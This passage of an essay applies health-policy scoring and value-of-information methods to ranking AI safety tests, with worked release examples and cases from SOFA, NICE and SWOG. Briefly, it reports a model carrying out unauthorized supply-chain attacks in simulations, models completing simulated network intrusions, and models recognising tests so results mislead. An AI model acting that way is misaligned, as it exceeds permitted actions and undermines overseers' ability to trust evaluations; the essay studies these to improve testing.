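The SOFA kidney score depends partly on creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. A person with long-standing kidney disease may have a level of 4 milligrams per deciliter on an ordinary day and get 3 points, the same as someone whose kidneys began to fail this week. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, so creatinine is a biased proxy for how likely they are to die of their current illness. A scheme that adds points for chronic illness could then count the same kidney disease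 twice.

*Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) tested SOFA on the records of patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. The score overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulated shortage, it wrongly excluded about 9% of all Black patients from the highest priority group. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the discrepancy.

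Disability groups had objected even earlier to the points for chronic illness, since people can live with such conditions for decades. Several states revised their plans in 2020 after complaints to the federal health department's civil rights office, and the Pittsburgh group later limited its own points to patients already close to death.

The designers could have caught the bias without waiting for a pandemic, because hospitals had years of intensive care records that included each patient's race, SOFA scores and survival. Unlike bedside judgment, the schemes were written down, so critics could read them and object before anyone died as a result. Hospitals rarely had to ration ventilators by points, so there is little evidence on whether doctors deciding for themselves would have saved more lives or treated Black patients more fairly.

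### Why NICE dropped value-based assessment

England's NICE nearly adopted a new scoring rule but decided against it. In 2014, at the government's request, it proposed replacing its special treatment of end-of-life drugs with "value-based assessment". QALYs would have counted for more if patients had a heavy burden of illness or if the disease greatly reduced their ability to take part in society.

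NICE planned to measure burden by the proportion of remaining healthy life that patients lose to a disease, and the effect on society by the number of QALYs they lose. The second measure favors the young. A 30-year-old who loses 20 of 40 expected QALYs scores higher on it than an 80-year-old who loses 5.5 of 6, even though the 80-year-old loses a larger proportion (92% versus 50%). Some respondents to the consultation feared that this would discriminate against older people. Others objected to different parts of the plan, and respondents did not agree on a replacement. In September 2014, NICE announced that it would not go ahead, citing the lack of consensus.

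Under the severity multiplier that NICE introduced eight years later, the 80-year-old qualifies for 1.2 because of the proportion lost, and the 30-year-old for 1.7 because of the total lost. In the meantime, committees continued to weigh most such considerations by discussion. Value-based assessment never took effect, so its decisions can't be compared with theirs. But the consultation brought out a serious objection while it was still easy to act on. If more people had examined the liver scheme's five-year limit, they might have raised a serious objection to that too.

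### Discussion, formulas and rules

How much a committee should rely on a formula is the subject of *Multicriteria Decision Analysis to Support Health Technology Assessment Agencies* (Baltussen, Marsh and colleagues, 2019). It reviews 36 studies and distinguishes three types of MCDA:

| Type | How the committee reaches a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Qualitative | It discusses a table of how each option performs on each criterion, without calculating a total |
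| Quantitative | It weights and scores the criteria, then discusses the totals |
| With decision rules | It follows agreed rules, such as a limit on cost per QALY that is higher for severe diseases, and discusses what the rules leave out |

Baltussen and colleagues advise agencies to do at least a qualitative MCDA and to include discussion in any type they use. Scores and weights can make decisions more consistent and easier to explain, but they are hard to design well. Decision rules, which agencies in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom use, might improve recommendations further, but researchers have hardly tested them.

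The five cases mostly support this advice. Oregon's commissioners fixed their list by discussing it and then adopting something close to decision rules, in which they ranked categories and moved items by hand. Romania's cutoffs gave people much less room to object to a particular result. A purely qualitative approach would not have been enough in Oregon, however, because 709 pairs are too many to compare by discussion alone.

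Organ allocation is an exception to the rule that people should discuss the totals. Donor lungs last only hours, so a committee can't meet to discuss each pairing of donor and patient. Marsh and colleagues make the more general point that no balance between discussion and calculation is best for every decision. When there is no time to discuss individual results, people have to discuss the design and the simulated results beforehand, and the monitoring data as they come in. The lung committee did both, and although a bad simulation undermined its early review, its review of the monitoring data succeeded.

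### Errors that leave no record

AI evaluators choose only a few projects a year, so they have time to discuss every result and to try their scoring rule on invented cases first. But mistakes will be much harder for them to detect afterward. The lung committee noticed its error within four months because hospitals record every patient's blood type. If an AI team ranks a risk too low, it won't build a test for it, and any harm may leave no record connecting it to a model. The team should run quick, cheap tests each year on a few risks chosen at random from the bottom of its ranking.

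## The size of a risk and the value of a test

Scoring methods rate a test higher if it addresses a serious, likely or neglected risk. Value of information analysis, the main alternative, starts from the decision the test is supposed to inform. If a developer would do the same thing whatever the result, the test has no value for that decision, however serious the risk.

Health economists use this method to judge whether a treatment needs another trial. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, prefer it to the usual practice of setting research priorities by seeking agreement among experts and other stakeholders. They consider that practice opaque and vulnerable to special interest groups.

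### A worked example

The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision after a test instead of without it. When the outcomes are costs,

value of a test = expected cost of the best choice without it − expected cost of choosing after seeing the result

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards costs 100. Safeguards cost 10 and, to keep the example simple, prevent all the harm.

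1. Without a test, release has an expected cost of 0.05 × 100 = 5 and safeguards cost 10. The developer releases the model, at an expected cost of 5.
2. With a perfect test, the developer pays for safeguards only if the model is dangerous. The expected cost is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.
3. The perfect test is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

Now suppose the chance of danger is 95%. Releasing the model without safeguards has an expected harm of 95, so the developer pays 10 for safeguards. A perfect test would save that money only in the 5% of cases where the model is safe, so it is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The expected harm without safeguards is 19 times as large as before, but the test is worth one-ninth as much.

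Real tests make mistakes. Suppose that a test detects 80% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of safe ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 models with a 5% chance of danger, the results would be:

| Result | Dangerous | Safe | Chance of danger | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40 | 95 | 29.6% | Safeguards |
| Negative | 10 | 855 | 1.2% | Release |

The developer pays 10 for safeguards on each of the 135 models that test positive, and loses 100 on each of the 10 dangerous models that the test misses. The total is 1,350 + 1,000 = 2,350, or 2.35 per model. The test is worth 5 − 2.35 = 2.65 per model, before subtracting what it costs to build and run.

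At a 95% chance of danger, the same test is worth nothing. A model that tests negative would still have an 81% chance of being dangerous, so the developer would use safeguards anyway. The test is most valuable when the developer is close to indifferent between the two choices, which here is at a 10% chance of danger:

| Chance of danger | Choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of the imperfect test |
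|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5% | Release | 4.5 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Either | 9 | 6.3 |
| 30% | Safeguards | 7 | 0.9 |
| 95% | Safeguards | 0.5 | 0 |

### Why a more severe harm can make a test worth less

Now suppose the chance of danger is again 5%, but the harm would cost 1,000 instead of 100. Releasing without safeguards has an expected cost of 50, so the developer uses safeguards by default. A perfect test is worth 9.5, about twice as much as before. Raising the harm to a million would not increase the test's value, because the test can save only the cost of unnecessary safeguards.

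The value of the imperfect test falls from 2.65 to zero, because even after a negative result, release would have an expected cost of about 11.6, more than the 10 for safeguards. A team that ranked its projects by severity would have moved this test up the list even though it was no longer useful.

This argument assumes that developers make the best choice on the evidence they already have, but they may not. If a developer would release the model without safeguards even at a 95% chance of danger, a perfect test that led it to use them would cut the expected loss from 95 to 9.5, a gain of 85.5. Safety frameworks that require safeguards only after a model crosses a tested threshold can create this situation. An evaluator should therefore ask what the developer will do without the test, as well as what it ought to do.

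The strength of the evidence needed also depends on the decision. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a simple rule for it:

τ = 1 / (L × O)

Here O is the prior odds that the model is unsafe, and L is the cost of wrongly releasing it divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. A clean result justifies release only if it is at most τ times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. In the example with a 95% chance of danger, O is 19. L is 9, because a wrong release costs 90 more than safeguards would have and unnecessary safeguards cost 10. To justify release, a clean result would have to be 19 × 9 = 171 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, but with the imperfect test it is only 4.5 times as likely.

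Kaur turns such thresholds into sample sizes. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, and initially thinks a model is equally likely to be unsafe or safer. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and a safer one does so half as often, the regulator needs 915 prompts with no harmful answer to tell them apart. If the unsafe model's rate is 0.01%, the regulator needs 92,097. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so a standard benchmark can be informative about common harms but provides very little evidence about rare catastrophic ones.

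A better attack method can provide more evidence than extra prompts. Using illustrative success rates, Kaur calculates that one failed attempt with an attack that works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. The attack would provide no evidence if it worked on 90% of both. Laboratories routinely build models with a known dangerous capability and can measure how often an attack works on them, but almost none report the result.

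### Ranking cancer trials

SWOG, a US network that runs publicly funded cancer trials, tried the method between February 2015 and December 2016. Carlson, Kim and colleagues estimated the value of nine proposed trials for the executive committee that decides which ones go forward for funding (*Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, 2018).

For each proposal, the researchers built a simple model of how patients' disease would progress and estimated how uncertain doctors were about the treatment. They simulated the results the trial might produce and compared the decisions doctors would make with and without those results. They then multiplied the gain per patient by the number of people likely to face the same decision over the next ten years.

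The estimates ran from −$2.1 billion to $16.4 billion. They could be negative because they included the price of the drugs, and a successful trial could lead doctors to use a drug that cost more than its health benefits were worth at $150,000 per QALY. Information itself should not have a negative value for someone who is free to ignore it.

The committee scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, both before and after it saw the estimates. Four of the nine show how loosely the scores followed them:

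| Proposed trial | Estimated value | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer of unknown origin | $16.4 billion | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Bladder cancer | $2.4 billion | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Gastric cancer | −$1.1 billion | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Colorectal cancer (the larger of two trials) | −$2.1 billion | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Eight of the nine scores changed, seven of them for the worse, but no proposal moved between approval and rejection. The committee left the trial with the highest estimate in last place, tied with the trial that had the lowest. The size of an estimate was not significantly related to the change in score. The estimates had little effect on the committee's decisions, though members may have had good reasons, since they also considered feasibility and scientific merit.

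Cancer specialists struggled to say how uncertain they were about a treatment, so the researchers surveyed whole disease committees and showed them how often past trials had succeeded. Some investigators complained that the method penalized them for drug prices they could not control, so the researchers added estimates that left out treatment costs. They also added estimates per patient because other investigators thought the method was unfair to rare cancers.

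In the final survey, every committee member who responded said they had known little or nothing about the method beforehand. By the end, 42% supported adding it to the review process, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed. Carlson and colleagues note a similar result from an earlier British pilot, in which committees found the estimates interesting and potentially useful but did not change their decisions.

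### Value of information for AI tests

No one appears to have published a value-of-information ranking of evaluations for different AI risks, but several recent papers use parts of the method. The closest is *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026), which covers how companies choose AI systems to try out. Srivastava treats the value of perfect information as the most a pilot could be worth, then estimates the value of what the specific pilot could teach. Srivastava recommends against funding the pilot if that value is less than its cost and the company has no other stated reason to run it.

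All of Srivastava's examples are synthetic, but one shows how a pilot can measure a system accurately and still be little help in deciding whether to expand it. A company pilots an automated refund system on 300 cases a day and plans to expand to 1,644. One percent of the system's actions are unsafe, each unsafe action costs $200, and the company will accept losses of up to $300,000 a year. At 300 cases a day, the expected annual loss is $219,000 even if nobody checks the system. At 1,644, reviewers would have to stop about 75% of the unsafe actions to stay within that limit, but the planned team would stop only about 31%.

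Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, study how to allocate a limited number of trials within a single evaluation. They used 824 recorded trials of an AI agent handling 70 airline customer service scenarios. They gave each scenario an impact score, from 1 for a failed lookup to 5 for a failure involving an irreversible action. An algorithm then used these scores, the scenarios' features and the failures so far to choose the next scenario. With 50 trials, the algorithm found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfect search could have found, compared with 25% when the trials were spread evenly.

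A simpler rule, multiplying each scenario's impact by its observed failure rate, found 82%, so most of the improvement does not require a sophisticated algorithm. The advantage nearly disappears when the budget is large enough to run most of the trials. The goal also differs from value of information, because a search for serious failures keeps returning to scenarios that are known to fail, even though seeing a failure again changes nothing once the developer has decided to fix it.

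The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a tool that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it once they are precise or stable enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ranking whole investigations. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and the paper ranks doubts about that argument by how much each one affects confidence in the conclusion, how likely it is to prove justified and how much effort it would take to resolve. An evaluator could rank proposed tests in much the same way.

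### The economists' objection to weighting cost

The examples so far have left out the cost of the test. The obvious way to include it in a weighted sum is to make low cost another criterion. *Developing and validating a multi-criteria decision analytic tool to assess the value of cancer clinical trials* includes total trial cost as one of seven weighted criteria.

*Does MCDA Trump CEA?* (Campillo-Artero, Puig-Junoy and Culyer, 2018) objects to this treatment of cost. (CEA is cost-effectiveness analysis.) When a health budget is limited, money spent on a new service is no longer available for other patients, and the benefit they lose is the service's opportunity cost. That cost depends on what the money would otherwise have paid for, which a committee cannot find out by asking its members how important cost is to them. If benefits have several dimensions, the analyst has to value the displaced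 services on all of them too.

Marsh and colleagues make the same objection, using the German heart sensor study. Its weights imply that, for a "major" improvement in effectiveness, stakeholders would pay 51% more than the difference between a "substantial" budget saving and a "substantial" budget increase, but the study did not define any of those amounts. Marsh and colleagues would leave economic criteria out of the MCDA and use it only to measure benefit, which analysts can then compare with the opportunity cost.

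Supporters of MCDA can reply that cost-effectiveness analysis leaves out things that people value. For choosing research, *Embedding stakeholder preferences in setting priorities for health research* credits MCDA with transparency, ease of use and broad involvement, although it criticizes existing scoring systems for arbitrary weights. Some supporters have proposed dividing a treatment's extra cost by its extra value on an MCDA scale. Campillo-Artero and colleagues think this ratio has even more problems than the usual cost per QALY. They agree that cost-effectiveness alone is not enough to justify a decision, but they would rather set out the other considerations for a committee to discuss than turn them all into numbers.

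The economists are right about cost, and Marsh, who led the second ISPOR report on good practice in MCDA, agrees with them. An evaluation team can still use MCDA to measure benefit, but it can't simply divide its weighted sums by cost, because a useless test can have a high weighted sum. Project D, the political risk that nobody can test for, has a weighted sum of 72.5. If a team could produce a useless test for it in one month, D would score 72.5 points per month, while B, with 64.5 points and six months of work, would score fewer than 11. Dividing by cost makes sense only if a worthless test scores zero, as it does with value of information or with the product of the scores.

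### Choosing several tests under one budget

Suppose a team has estimated the value of four tests, each of which would inform a different decision:

| Test | Value | Staff-months | Value per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| X | 7 | 6 | 1.17 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Z | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

With ten months available, a team that starts with the most valuable test builds W, for a value of 9. A team that ranks tests by value per month builds Z and X, for a total value of 10, and has two months left. This is the main argument for ranking tests by benefit relative to the resources they need.

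The rule can fail when projects are large compared with the budget. With 12 months, it still selects Z and X and leaves four months unused. W and Z would be worth 12, and X and Y would be worth 13. With only a few candidates, the team can list every combination that fits the budget and choose the best one.

The same table shows why staff time should not have a fixed weight. Increasing the budget from eight months to ten leaves the best achievable total at 10, while increasing it from ten to 12 raises the total to 13. The value of two extra months depends on what the team could build with them, so no single weight can represent both cases.

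The values of tests can be added together only when the tests inform different decisions. In the release example, two perfect tests for the same danger are together worth 4.5, the same as one alone, because the second adds no new information. A team should therefore recalculate the value of the remaining tests each time it chooses one, as it should with overlapping risks.

Projects can also fail. *Optimizing cancer clinical trials research investment decisions in the United States* treats nine SWOG trial proposals as an investment portfolio. The return is the value of the information, and the risk is that a trial recruits less than half the patients it needs. For an evaluation team, the equivalent risk is that it never produces a valid test. If X had a 50% chance of failing in this way, its expected value would fall to 3.5, and W and Z would become the best choice for 12 months.

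### How long a test stays informative

SWOG's analysts assumed that a trial's results would matter for ten years, but tests of AI capabilities can become uninformative much sooner. The research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model also scored 100% on ExploitBench.

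*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models. Scores become less useful for this before they reach the maximum. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that models solve the easy questions first, so a shrinking share of the test provides any information.

Cyber tests have followed a similar path. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, and that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos then completed all of AISI's attack simulations of the time, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. On December 1, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised Zero Energy,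 its hardest network, in every completed run. The models faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access.

The Zero Energy result was still useful because the institute took it as support for OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cybersecurity. But the next, stronger model will almost certainly succeed too, so running the same test on it is unlikely to change that rating. The test could still inform decisions about smaller models, or help show whether safeguards and active defenders can stop an attack.

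As AI progresses, a capability test moves down the table of values in the release example, from a 1% chance of danger toward 95%. Suppose five successive models have the five chances in that table, and ignore what each result would reveal about the next model. The imperfect test would be worth 0 + 2.65 + 6.3 + 0.9 + 0 = 9.85 if it were ready for the first model, but only 0.9 if it were not ready until the fourth. A team should therefore estimate how many important decisions will remain when it finishes a test, and a quick, rough version may be worth more than a thorough one that arrives late.

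*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends designing benchmarks so that the best models initially score between 0.1% and 10%. FrontierMath Tier 4 met that standard and lasted 14 months. Making a test harder might make it last longer, but as Mougan and colleagues point out, a test that is too hard also provides little information. Building a test in parts may be better, because the team can then replace the tasks and keep the software that runs them.

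Tests of how a model tends to behave may stay useful longer than tests of what it can do, because behavior does not consistently improve or worsen as models become more capable. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. This potential durability counts in favor of projects B and C, although models that recognize a test can make its results misleading long before scores reach a ceiling.

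### When nobody can do the calculation

Calculating the value of information requires a prior probability, which for a new AI risk may be little more than a guess, but a range can be enough. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) proposes calculating the value for every probability that fits the evidence and reporting the lowest and highest results. If the chance of danger in the release example is between 2% and 30%, the imperfect test is worth between 0.46 and 6.3. A developer should build the test if it costs less than 0.46 and reject it if it costs more than 6.3. If the cost is between those figures, the choice depends on which probability the developer believes.

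In this example, the test's value peaks at a probability of 10%, which is inside the range, so checking only the two ends would miss it. If the evidence fits any probability from 0% to 100%, the test could be worth anything from 0 to 6.3, a range too wide to help with most real budgets.

Having no decision for a test to inform is a more serious problem than not knowing a probability. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to find out whether a result will settle a decision by itself or go to experts who will weigh it with other evidence. For a diffuse political risk such as D, there may be no one with the authority to act on a result, or no agreement on how to respond. Early research can also be valuable because it reveals a danger that nobody had thought to make a decision about, in which case any figure for its value of information would be mostly invented.

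MCDA can reduce a long list of proposals to a few that are worth the effort of defining decisions and estimating probabilities. *Value of Research Analyses in Research Prioritization of Cancer Genomic Applications* describes a project that used this approach. Thirteen stakeholders ranked six possible uses of genomic tests on nine criteria, and the researchers then calculated the value of perfect information for only the top three.

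The scoring may discard a test that would have proved valuable. To make this less likely, an evaluation team could shortlist more tests than it can afford to build and add a criterion for how likely a test's result is to change a decision. Scorers should have to name the decision and the person who would make it. Like feasibility, this criterion would work best as a screen or a multiplier.

*Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, which advises researchers on how to run trials, uses value of information as one criterion among several. It encourages more research on a method of recruiting patients if the research could bring in at least 4.71 extra participants per 1,000. That figure is the median for existing recruitment methods, so half of them meet the cutoff whether or not the research would be worth its cost. An AI team that sets a cutoff should base it on what else its staff could build in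 the same time.

Suppose B and C both reach the shortlist. The company already monitors all the research its models do, and would keep doing so after a clean result on C's sabotage test. It has not decided whether to delay its next release over emotional dependence, but says a bad result on B's test would make it delay. B's test should then come first, even though C is the more severe risk. If the company were considering ending its monitoring, C's test could be worth far more.
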